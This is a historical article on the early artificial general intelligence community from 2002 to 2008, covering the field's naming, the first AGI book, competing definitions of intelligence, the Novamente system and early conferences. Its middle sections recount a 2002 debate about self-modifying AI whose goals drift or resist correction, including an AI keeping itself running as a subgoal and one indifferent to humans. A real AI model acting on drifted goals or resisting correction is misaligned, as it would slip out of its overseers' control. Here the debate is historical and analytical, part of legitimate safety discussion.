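# The emergence of the artificial general intelligence research community, 2002 to 2008

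## How the field got its name and its first book

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. The term also refers to research aimed at building it. Between 2002 and 2008 a few dozen people turned this research into a small field, with a first book, a workshop in 2006 and a conference in 2008. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin did much of the organising. Goertzel was an American mathematician who had left academia to build a thinking machine, and Pennachin was a software engineer who ran research and development for him.

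The goal of building artificial general intelligence is much older than the name. The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build machines that could think in general, and one of their earliest programs was called the General Problem Solver. The ambitious projects failed. As Pei Wang recounts in the online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), mainstream researchers of the 1970s and 1980s gradually turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions, partly because they had recognised how hard the original problem was. Such work is usually called narrow AI, or AI built for one task or domain. It had real successes, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing else. Researchers still disagree about whether the turn to narrow AI was a retreat or a sign of maturity. Wang, who belonged to Goertzel's circle, thinks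 it left AI as a set of loosely related subfields without a common foundation.

### Webmind

Goertzel first tried to build a general intelligence at a company, Webmind, which got its seed money in early 1998. A week after it folded, he wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) that its task had been to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The design was based on what he called the psynet model, in which a mind is a collection of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. To cover its costs in the meantime, the company planned to use parts of the unfinished engine to predict financial markets from the news.

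Webmind's money came from a co-founder's family, then readers of a *Wall Street Journal* article, then venture capital. One venture capitalist pitched the company to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see," because either the machine would think and make them rich, or they would have a good story about a swindle. Goertzel conceded that the market predictor sold more slowly than he had expected and that machine intelligence took longer than he had projected, because he had never done large-scale software engineering. When the internet bubble burst, investors lost interest in such bets. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

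The company's staff mattered more to what followed than its software did. Pennachin had been vice-president of research and development, and Wang had joined with a half-finished AI system of his own. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who later co-founded DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel in New York. By the end of 2001, Goertzel and Pennachin had started on a successor system, Novamente, and begun collecting chapters for a book.

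Some of the other people in this history met on SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up for arguments about advanced AI. (The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about the future are.) Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a typical quarrel, in October 2002, posters argued over whether intelligence has to be learned by reinforcement, as in animal brains, or whether someone could program it. One poster called the first view nonsense, and Hibbard (2002), in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, agreed but denied having held it.

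Yudkowsky's terms were used throughout the period. A seed AI is an AI that rewrites its own design to become more intelligent. Each improvement may make it a better designer, so the next may come sooner. If this cycle runs fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence. A Friendly AI is designed to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it improves itself. Staying benevolent is the difficult part, because a program that can rewrite its own design can also rewrite whatever made it benevolent.

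### Choosing the name

The book's working title was "Real AI", a phrase Goertzel had used at Webmind for the company's goal. The title implied that other researchers' work was not real AI. Goertzel recalled in a blog post of 28 August 2011, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that he decided it was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the other suggestions.

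The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to the term. The opposite of strong is weak, and calling other people's systems weak seemed needlessly insulting, particularly when Deep Blue was strong at chess. The phrase also had another meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis, which he attacked, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Someone could build a general problem-solver without taking any position on that thesis. "AGI" kept the familiar letters "AI" and echoed the *g* factor, the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

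Who thought of the name is less certain than the 2011 post suggests. In a 2020 interview for AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel said that either Legg or Peter Voss, a Californian AI entrepreneur, came up with it in a private email discussion, and that both may believe they invented it. He added that Wang had wanted "GAI", which follows Chinese word order, but the others worried about how Americans would pronounce it. The billing for MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*, a talk from June 2025, lists Voss as a co-coiner. Legg describes the name as his own idea in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He remembers that Goertzel wanted to write about the old vision of thinking machines, and that he told Goertzel that if generality was the point, they should just put "general" in the name.

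These are all recollections, and the earliest was about nine years old when Goertzel wrote it down. Legg places the exchange a year or so after he had worked with Goertzel, which fits a date of 2002, a year or so after Webmind's collapse. Documents from that year narrow the date further. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), a questionnaire for comparing rival designs, already used both the full phrase and the abbreviation on 20 May 2002, if the date on a 2004 repost is right. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a preprint of a chapter for the book, gave the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Yudkowsky was still using that title in a mailing-list message of 7 November 2002. The new phrase was therefore the subtitle for at least some months, and did not simply replace "Real AI" as Goertzel's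 telling implies.

None of the 2002 group knew that the phrase was already in print. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, had used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) also defined it, which the 2002 group did not do when they picked the name. He meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military job that requires intelligence. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

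Gubrud's paper warned that replacing people with machines would remove a limit on the pace of an arms race, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. He thought the worst case was general AI arriving together with self-replicating molecular factories, since each side could then multiply its arsenal within days and would feel pressure to strike first. He knew the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human understanding, but he feared a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" even more. This danger differs from the one that occupied Yudkowsky, because in Gubrud's scenario the machines may do exactly what their governments want.

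Legg now says that Gubrud's definition is much like his own, which is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. He also half regrets leaving the term undefined. He had meant it to name a field of study, but people online soon began asking when "AGI" would arrive, and using the term for a kind of machine made a definition necessary. The lack of a definition still causes trouble. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a definition or a test when they suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

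### The book

Goertzel's dates need checking against the documents. In both 2011 and 2020 he dated the book's publication to 2005, but Springer published the hardcover on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright, which is why people cite it under either year. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* that the book had been three years in the making. Counting from 2001 or 2002, that dates the preface to about 2004 or 2005, and the delay before publication may explain his error. Goertzel also recalled meeting Gubrud at the second AGI conference "in 2010", but it took place in March 2009.

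The book has twelve chapters and runs to about five hundred pages. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote the introduction and a chapter on Novamente. Wang presented his logic of intelligence, and Voss argued for pursuing general intelligence directly instead of waiting for narrow AI to add up to it. Hugo de Garis described artificial brains evolved in hardware. Jürgen Schmidhuber had two chapters, one of them on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, contributed a mathematical theory, and Yudkowsky wrote the last chapter.

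The editors said they were naming an existing body of research that had kept a low profile and never had a name. They were about half right, since most of the projects did predate the book. Wang was working on his system before he joined Webmind, and Webmind itself had been an AGI project in all but name. It is less clear that the projects formed one body of research. Goertzel recruited the contributors by writing to people he knew, several of them former employees or acquaintances from futurist circles. Their methods had little in common, and the shared name did much to make their work a field.

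The editors loosely defined AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. They preferred this to "human-level intelligence", a phrase then gaining ground at academic workshops, because human ability is too uneven to be a good standard for a machine designed differently. They distinguished the work from ordinary AI by its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". They therefore excluded narrow AI, as well as purely theoretical work that never addresses the details of software.

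Goertzel and Pennachin chose chapters less strictly than their test implied. They admitted that some came close to pure theory, but justified including them by saying that usable details seemed likely to follow in the medium term. They also reported that serious estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from five years to centuries. "Short term" is best read as a statement of intent. These people meant to start building now, and an author qualified by sharing that aim or by being useful to someone who did.

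### Three ideas of intelligence

Hutter, Wang and Goertzel gave three conflicting accounts of what intelligence is, which matters if the goal is to engineer it.

For Hutter, intelligence is the ability to collect reward across all computable environments. An agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent performs an action, $a_k$, and receives an observation, $o_k$, and a reward, $r_k$, which is just a number. This goes on until a final cycle, *m*. Hutter called the ideal agent AIXI, and in its usual notation it chooses each action by the formula

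$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and each program *q* is a hypothesis about what the environment is. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question, which excludes any program that contradicts the agent's experience. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit program counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one. This preference for shorter explanations is a form of Occam's razor. The total weight measures how probable a given course of events is.

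The bracket in the middle, $r_k + \cdots + r_m$, is the total reward from now until the end. The formula multiplies it by that probability and adds up over everything the agent might observe, which gives an expected value. Each "max" stands for a later choice, on the assumption that the agent will make the best one. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that starts the best plan.

The formula's appeal is that nothing in it is specific to any task. But no computer can run it, because it requires knowing what every possible program will output, and no general procedure can determine even whether a program will ever finish. Hutter offered a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* running for at most time *t*. This version is computable in principle, but the work grows in proportion to $2^l$, so it is infeasible for any *l* of interest.

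Wang took the opposite approach, defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, a real mind has fixed, finite capacity. New tasks can arise at any moment and require a timely response, and future experience may always contradict what the mind believes. Wang considered coping with these conditions to be what intelligence consists of, so a theory that assumes them away is no longer about intelligence.

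His system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), follows from this. It has no axioms, so any belief can be revised. Each statement, such as "ravens are black," has a frequency and a confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. Confidence is *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *w* is the amount of evidence and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Nine black ravens out of ten give a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. Confidence rises with evidence but never reaches 1. Tasks compete for processor time, and NARS returns the best answer it has found when the time runs out. According to Wang, AIXI is general because it can solve all computable problems, while NARS is general because it can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. He adds that critics find AIXI unrealistic and NARS vague.

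Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. This is the loosest of the three definitions, since it prescribes no mechanism or ideal and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. It suited Goertzel because he planned to combine many techniques in one system and wanted to count whatever worked as intelligence.

Deep Blue shows how the three definitions differ. It scores barely above zero on Hutter's measure, because chess is only one of infinitely many computable environments, and a program that is useless in the others earns reward on a tiny fraction of the total weight. It does better under Goertzel's definition, since beating Kasparov is a complex goal and Deep Blue achieved it, though that was its only goal and its environment was a chessboard with fixed rules. Under Wang's definition it has almost no intelligence. It did play against a clock, which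 is one kind of scarcity, but it could not take on a task its designers had not foreseen, and without changes from them it would have played its thousandth game the same way as its first.

A program might begin with no knowledge of chess, learn from experience, and still lose to children after a year. Wang would call it more intelligent than Deep Blue. Goertzel would not, judging by the chess alone. Hutter would need to know whether the same learning earns reward in other environments. The sharpest disagreement is over AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible in Hutter's theory. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, as Wang requires, but it falls outside his definition because it has unlimited computing power.

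This disagreement affects what researchers build. A follower of Hutter looks for computable approximations to an ideal, while Wang thought the ideal was the wrong place to start. The editors took a middle position, praising the work of Hutter and Schmidhuber as a meaningful formalisation of the ultimate goal but saying that it was not in itself a practical way to reach that goal.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

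Yudkowsky rejected the hope of a single formula outright. In "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" he diagnosed AI's past failures as "physics envy", the search for one simple principle from which all of intelligence would follow. Evolution did not build minds that way. A mind is a "supersystem" of specialised and interdependent parts, and taking one out may leave something that does not work at all. He set out five levels of organisation, each built on the one below:

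- **Code** is the bottom layer, the programs themselves, where a human has neurons.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision, which pick out structure in raw input and can also produce mental imagery.
- **Concepts** are reusable patterns that a mind abstracts from experience.
- **Thoughts** are combinations of concepts, put together for the occasion much as a sentence is put together from words.
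- **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that serves some purpose, such as explaining, planning or designing.

In his view, early AI researchers had mostly tried to start near the top, writing down symbols for concepts and leaving out the sensory machinery that gives human concepts their content.

Yudkowsky thought human designers, who can plan ahead, could put all the necessary parts together in crude form, get a complete but "imbecilic" mind, and improve it from there. He did not expect AI to repeat human evolution, in which very complex animals came first and general intelligence last. Once an AI has any intelligence at all, he argued, it can use that intelligence to help build the rest. Such a system is a seed AI, and the last part of the chapter covers the advantages it would have over humans in improving itself. Yudkowsky was already arguing that such a machine had to be Friendly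 from the start. In the same year, he was also writing this chapter on how one might work, and the book's editors wanted to build their own soon.

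## Novamente and the dispute over its goals

Novamente was both a design for an AGI and the company that developed it. The name is Portuguese for "again", and Goertzel (2007) told an audience that it also meant "new mind". About two-thirds of the design came from existing narrow AI. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that each established technique captured some aspect of intelligence well, but that AI lacked a way to combine them. They wanted several techniques to work on one shared store of knowledge at the same time, with each changing the knowledge the others used.

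### How the design worked

Goertzel and Pennachin describe Novamente as storing knowledge in a network of nodes and links. For example, it stores the statement that New York is a megalopolis as a node for New York, a node for megalopolises, and an "inheritance" link from the first to the second. Every node and link has two sets of numbers. One set gives the probability that the item is true and the amount of evidence for that probability. The other gives the item's importance, which determines how much processor time it gets, and its long-term value, which determines whether it stays in memory. A few hundred small programs, called MindAgents, take turns working on the network.

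Some MindAgents draw inferences. If the network also contains the belief that megalopolises have subways, the system can deduce that New York probably has one. The deduction rule comes from elementary probability. Write *A* for New York, *B* for megalopolis and *C* for having a subway, and assume that once the system knows whether something is a megalopolis, learning that it is New York adds nothing about subways. Then

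$$P(C|A) = P(B|A)\,P(C|B) + \bigl(1-P(B|A)\bigr)\,\frac{P(C)-P(B)\,P(C|B)}{1-P(B)}$$

The first term covers the case in which New York is a megalopolis. The second covers the case in which it is not, and the fraction is the probability of a subway in a city that isn't a megalopolis. In an invented example, the system gives a probability of 0.9 to New York being a megalopolis and 0.8 to a megalopolis having a subway, while 5% of all cities are megalopolises and 10% have subways. The two terms are 0.72 and a little under 0.01, which add up to about 0.73. If a travel database then gives a probability of 0.99, based on nine times as much evidence, the system takes a weighted average of the two probabilities to get 0.96.

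Other rules produce guesses. If money often flows from a certain bank to Luxembourg, and M. Jones has a lot of money in that bank, the system may infer that Jones is sending money to Luxembourg. Goertzel and Pennachin called this conclusion speculative but possibly interesting. They also allowed circular reasoning, which most logical systems forbid, and expected the probabilities across the network to become roughly consistent.

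No computer could draw every possible inference, so the system has to prioritize. An inference program picks items at random, with a probability proportional to their importance. When a user asks about New York, the importance of that node rises, and some of the increase spreads along links to neighbours such as megalopolises and immigration. The system is then more likely to reason about them. If that reasoning produces nothing interesting, their importance decays to a resting level that depends on how useful they have been.

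The system also learns by evolving small programs. To learn what distinguishes megalopolises, it could generate many candidate programs, each of which predicts from a city's other properties whether it is a megalopolis, and score them. It would then build a statistical model of what the best candidates have in common and use it to generate the next batch. *Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004), a paper for a symposium on human-level intelligence, presented this method and probabilistic inference as the system's two primary algorithms. The method works only for small programs, because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. Goertzel and Pennachin planned to build larger programs from small ones that the system had already learned.

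The system's concept of New York ends up as a cluster of many nodes and links that tend to become active together, which the designers called a map. A concept such as friendliness would also be a map, and much of the later dispute depended on this.

### What existed by 2008

Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente in their book as "completely designed and partially implemented", and estimated that finishing it would take one to two years. Basic inference, attention allocation, clustering and a limited form of program evolution already existed. The designers still planned to add more advanced inference and to make the software learn procedures that would satisfy a goal and carry them out as a coordinated series of actions. The existing software could find patterns, but it could not yet use a goal to direct its behaviour. The designers admitted that their results so far were closer to data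 mining than to ambitious AGI.

The data mining was work for paying customers. In one application, the software searched measurements of gene activity for rules. One rule it found for five yeast genes was roughly that when three of them are at low levels and a fourth, SWI5, is extremely active, SWI5 will decline and the fifth, ACE2, will rise. A sister company, Biomind, licensed software for this kind of analysis to the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Centers for Disease Control, according to the biographical note *Ben Goertzel*. Other work included consulting for the US Army's Intelligence and Security Command. Goertzel said that such customers needed fairly simple pattern mining or language analysis, and none wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself.

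In the same talk, published in early 2007, he put Novamente at perhaps 40% complete, so the one-to-two-year estimate had been badly wrong. A shortage of money explains part of the delay. Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only recently gained three full-time staff. He still thought AGI was possible within five years if the project got enough funding and everything went right. At that point his team was teaching a humanoid figure in a simulated world, which walked awkwardly, to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists.

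The team then moved on to virtual animals in the online world Second Life. The animals learned tricks from a human teacher through imitation, reward and correction. The programme of AGI-08, the first AGI conference, lists a paper on this method by Goertzel, Pennachin and six colleagues, and another by David Hart and Goertzel on OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI research. OpenCog, which was a set of tools for building an AGI rather than a finished one, began in January 2008 with the release of code from the Novamente system. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, paid for some of the early development.

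### A Friendliness goal for Novamente

The dispute over Novamente's goals took place in 2002, when most of Novamente was still on paper. It began with a treatise from the year before. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* proposed an AI with Friendliness as its only supergoal, or top goal. All its other goals would be subgoals, valued only as far as the AI expected them to serve Friendliness. It would keep itself running, for example, because it could do more good that way. When such an AI rewrote itself, it would choose changes that made it more Friendly, which would preserve the goal. Goertzel endorsed the treatise as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

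Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to explain how Novamente's goals would work. In *Novamente goal system*, posted to SL4 on 8 March, Goertzel (2002) replied with a rough draft of a section from a book he was writing about the system. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but he thought two measures would have much the same effect. The programmers would constantly feed activation to a node named MaximizeFriendliness to keep it at the centre of the system's attention. They would also encourage the system to form inheritance links from its other goals to this one, so that it came to treat them as subgoals of Friendliness.

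He doubted that the arrangement would last, because the AI could undergo goal drift. Sooner or later, he argued, it would make a small error while modifying itself and become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this poorer judgement to guide the next modification, which might make it worse again. The same thing could happen without any error if the AI's idea of Friendliness shifted a little with each successful change.

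Goertzel thought that the obvious remedy, a second goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change, would be extremely difficult to achieve because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from all the others. After a rewrite, the Friendliness node could look the same but mean something different because the nodes and links around it had changed. An AI could keep following a rule to make people "happy" even after its idea of happiness had shifted. His best suggestion was continual contact with people. Humans who talk to one another tend to keep their concepts aligned, and an AI living among friendly humans might do so too. He did not claim that this would be enough.

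### Would the goal drift?

Small risks matter here because they compound over many rewrites. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 0.99 probability of preserving the meaning of Friendliness, independently of the others. The probability that the meaning survives 100 rewrites is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. For the meaning to have a 0.99 probability of surviving all 100, each rewrite would need to preserve it with a probability of about 0.9999.

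Yudkowsky had argued a few weeks earlier, on 19 February, that the default problem was the opposite one. He feared that an AI's goals would be permanently stable even when they were stupid or wrong, because an AI judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and by that standard almost any change looks bad. A poster on SL4 later made a similar point, saying that no sane mother would alter her brain to stop loving her children.

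On 3 May Yudkowsky applied this thinking to drift in self-modifying AI. Goertzel had compared such an AI to the weather, a complex system whose stability nobody can predict from first principles. Yudkowsky replied that weather does not make choices. He argued that a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself does not drift at random, and that anyone who thinks it does will overlook the forces that keep it on course.

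He was denying that the rewrites in the invented example are independent. A mind that cares about Friendliness will look for its mistakes and repair them. If it catches 99 of every 100 before they do harm, the risk per rewrite falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the goal has a 0.99 probability of surviving 100 rewrites.

This answer works well for errors that the AI can recognise but poorly for the error Goertzel described, which damages the AI's ability to recognise errors. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of Friendliness will check its work against that idea and find no errors. The mother in the analogy would refuse to stop loving her children, but she might not notice her idea of what is good for them changing over twenty years. Yudkowsky was also describing a Friendly AI that someone had already built correctly, and his description is not evidence that anyone could build one.

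Yudkowsky's February message gives a better reply, proposing that the AI treat its current goals as a possibly mistaken approximation of what they are supposed to refer to. When its programmers say "oops", the AI will then understand that they have told it something about its real goal. This gives it a standard outside its own current judgement. It also brings Yudkowsky closer to Goertzel than either acknowledged, since both were now relying on people to correct the AI's concept. They still disagreed about how far a design could guarantee that the AI would keep accepting correction.

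Human evolution was the one real case the dispute could draw on. A poster called Zero Powers pointed out that genes had "designed" people to reproduce, and that people had become clever enough to enjoy sex and use contraception. Yudkowsky answered that evolution lost control because it gave people drives without knowledge of what the drives were for. That answer is weak, because people now know why they have a sex drive and still use contraception. To stay Friendly, an AI would have to care about the reasons behind its goals as well as know them.

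### "Thoughts on AI Morality"

In an essay of May 2002 with this title, Goertzel (2002) went further. He now argued that Friendliness was the wrong top goal even if programmers could install it. The argument rests on the dual network, his model of mind, in which a hierarchy with abstract concepts at the top is joined to a web of associations. It runs as follows:

1. In a dual network, the parts of the mind that handle abstract concepts largely control the parts that handle the more specific concepts beneath them.
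2. Complex systems tend towards this structure, so an AI that keeps modifying itself will end up with it, whatever its designers started with.
3. Abstract values at the top of the hierarchy are therefore the most likely to survive self-modification.
4. Friendliness to humans is a concrete value, since it concerns one particular species. It is also an unnatural one for a mind that is not human.
5. An AI that starts with Friendliness at the top will therefore overturn its whole system of values as it develops. Designers should put abstract values at the top and teach it to be good to humans as a consequence of them.

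Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AGI to have into easy and hard ones. The easy values included creating new patterns, maintaining a diversity of patterns and preserving old patterns that had proved useful. Programmers could wire these in because they can be measured mathematically. Novamente's design included a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals, and the system would feel pleasure whenever it satisfied an easy value. Keeping itself healthy was also an easy value. In theory an AI could work out that it should look after itself in order to do good, but his team had found that early prototypes needed an immediate signal that using up all their memory was bad.

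The hard values concerned life and happiness. Programmers could not write code that rewarded Novamente for making people happy, because it would first have to learn from experience what a happy person was. By then, its concept of happiness would be spread across so many nodes and links that programmers would struggle to find it, and connecting it to the PleasureNode might distort it. Goertzel preferred to let human teachers trigger the PleasureNode directly when the AI was around happy people and other living things. This required senses good enough to recognise them, which Novamente lacked, and he had put off that work for at least a couple of years. Without such senses, he warned, an AI might become superhumanly intelligent and care only about things like mathematics and weather data.

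The values in this plan that are most likely to last do the least for people. An AI that loves new and diverse patterns has no particular reason to keep humans alive, and might prefer to use their atoms for something else. Protecting humans depends on the hard values, which Goertzel said had only "a prayer of survival". Being good to humans would be even less secure, because the AI would have to derive it from a more general respect for life. He wrote that human life might then have roughly the status that cows have in human morality. Elsewhere in the essay, he used capital punishment and abortion to show how differently people interpret the same basic value. If humans, who share a biology, derive such different rules from "value human life", an AI could derive almost any rule from "value life".

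Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, replied on 6 May with a different objection. He thought Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with that of events. "Animal" is a more abstract category than "dog", but goals are arranged by which events lead to which. A woman may study veterinary medicine, a highly abstract subject, to save her sick dog, in which case the top goal is concrete and the abstract one serves it. Yudkowsky added that human goals tend to involve moderately abstract categories that one can still picture, such as "chair" rather than "furniture". He thought Friendliness might well be such a category, or become one for an AI as it developed. Even a very abstract version could be stable if the AI kept getting feedback, if only from a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

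Novamente's notation supports his diagnosis. In the March post, Goertzel proposed marking a goal as a subgoal of Friendliness with an inheritance link, the same kind of link that marks New York as a megalopolis. Using one symbol for both "is a kind of" and "is a means to" makes the two relations easy to confuse.

Goertzel had a partial defence, because he had openly stated the connection between control and abstraction. His first premise was that control tends to follow abstraction in any mind that works well. Yudkowsky's distinction does not refute this claim about how minds organise themselves, but the evidence for it was thin. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the control side of the dual network was not programmed into Novamente and would emerge only if all the parts worked together properly. Goertzel had hoped that the structures of mind would emerge through experience in Antimagicians,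 a program he wrote in 1994, but they did not. Yudkowsky's alternative also had a gap, because his knowledge of middling categories came from human beings, and an AI might categorise the world differently.

Goertzel called the essay speculation and said that definite claims about the right route to a moral AGI would be premature until researchers had moderately intelligent systems to experiment on. He was right that neither side could calculate the probability of drift. Waiting is a problem, though, because whoever builds the experimental system has to choose its goals before the results are in. The decisive experiment also requires an AI that can substantially rewrite itself, the ability that made the question urgent. Novamente was far from having such an AI in 2008, when its virtual animals were learning tricks.

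## The 2006 workshop and the 2008 Memphis conference

On 20 and 21 May 2006, the people behind several of Novamente's rivals met in North Bethesda, Maryland, to compare designs. Around 40 researchers attended, according to Wang's online guide. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a small nonprofit, hosted the workshop. Its director, Bruce Klein, who was also president of the Novamente company, organised it with Goertzel, Wang and Phil Goetz.

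Goertzel (2007) thought the workshop was probably the first large "collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". The academic and industry researchers included Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, and Sam Adams, who led an IBM project to simulate a mind. Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis were among the futurists. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was, since many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. The blogger LaBlogga (2006) complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, on the workshop's second day, that people there and at a Singularity Summit at Stanford the week before mostly worked in isolation and preferred theory to action.

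### The designs in Bethesda

Goertzel and Wang published the papers from the 2006 workshop in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter contributed a list of about 70 definitions of intelligence, and the AI designs in the book were nearly as varied.

Franklin presented LIDA, a model meant to cover all of human cognition. It runs in short cycles of perceiving, attending and choosing an action, and anything more complicated, such as deliberation, takes many cycles. Nicholas Cassimatis started from a premise close to Novamente's, that existing algorithms could between them do most of what human intelligence does, but no single algorithm could do it all. He proposed breaking the algorithms into small steps that use the same basic operations, so that one program could combine the strengths of several. Eric Baum doubted that human intelligence is general. He thought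 evolution had given people compact programs for the kinds of problem they faced in nature, and he was writing software that copied the way he solved Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

Richard Loosemore's objection applied to most of the other approaches. In many complex systems, nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules its parts follow. If a mind is like that, a designer cannot work out on paper which mechanisms will produce intelligence, and has to find them by systematic experiment. Novamente was open to this criticism because its designers expected important structures of the mind to emerge once the parts were working together.

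Franklin suggested using LIDA as a common framework for comparing designs. After the workshop, Goertzel turned the idea into a list of questions, which he, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich each answered about their own system. The answers were a start on a shared vocabulary, but they described what the designers intended, and nobody ran the four systems on the same task.

Goertzel thought the "AGI Winter" was thawing. He pointed out that most of the 2006 book dated from 2002 and 2003, and that the new volume had more experiments and more detailed designs. The experiments were modest. In one, Novamente learned to play fetch in a simulated world from repeated rewards for partial success. The team used only logical inference and simple pattern-finding in perception, leaving out evolutionary learning and attention allocation to test the inference on its own. This was reasonable experimental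 practice, but it meant that the experiment did not test Novamente's central idea of combining techniques.

### How soon?

The workshop ended with two panels, one on responsible AGI and the other on the question "What are the bottlenecks, and how soon to AGI?" The second panel's speakers, according to dblp's *AGI 2006*, were Adams, Baum, Franklin, de Garis, Goertzel, Goetz, Wang and Steve Grand, a British programmer known for the artificial-life game *Creatures*.

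A viewer who had studied AI at Birmingham summarised the video in a blog post, *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* The panellists complained of too little money, too few researchers, awkward programming languages, toy problems that failed to interest investors, and the lack of a common vocabulary. They also worried that they did not know exactly what they were trying to build, and that an emergent system is hard to build because nobody can test it piece by piece. When someone asked whether the field had become a science, the only panellist to answer said no, it had always been engineering.

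Computing power and training data are not on that list, but both turned out to be essential to the systems that later revived interest in AGI. Money can buy much of both, so the complaint about funding was partly right.

The panellists' forecasts ranged from within the next decade to the end of the century. The blogger did not record who gave which forecast, but The New Atlantis (2009) reported Goertzel telling an audience that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left. (The singularity is the point at which self-improving AI outruns human understanding.) He added that it would take ten years only if people really tried, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

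The forecasts with the earliest dates were wrong. In 2016 the most celebrated AI system was AlphaGo, built by Legg's company DeepMind. It beat one of the world's best Go players but could only play Go. The end-of-century forecasts could still prove right, but they now look much too late. By 2026, language models worked across a very wide range of subjects, and people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived.

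At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Many respondents were probably students, and some may have taken the question to include consciousness, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts believed.

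Better evidence about the AGI community comes from a 2009 survey of people at its second conference, reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel, 2010). According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 respondents' median dates for an AI passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Chatbots have since passed versions of the test, well ahead of the 2040 median. The respondents also said that an extra $100 billion would change their dates by only a few years, which seems inconsistent with the 2006 panel's complaints about money.

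Goertzel's best forecast was about the field itself. In early 2007 he expected a single exciting announcement to set off a renaissance of AGI research within 5 to 15 years, or between 2012 and 2022. Deep learning took off in 2012, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the revival came from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and nobody had brought a design of that kind to the Bethesda workshop.

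### The conference in Memphis

The organisers next wanted a larger, more formal event. On 26 April, Goertzel (2007) told the SL4 list in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08) would take place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, with Franklin as chair. Williams (2007) sent the same call for papers, *CFP*, to a mailing list for specialists in knowledge representation, a long-established branch of AI.

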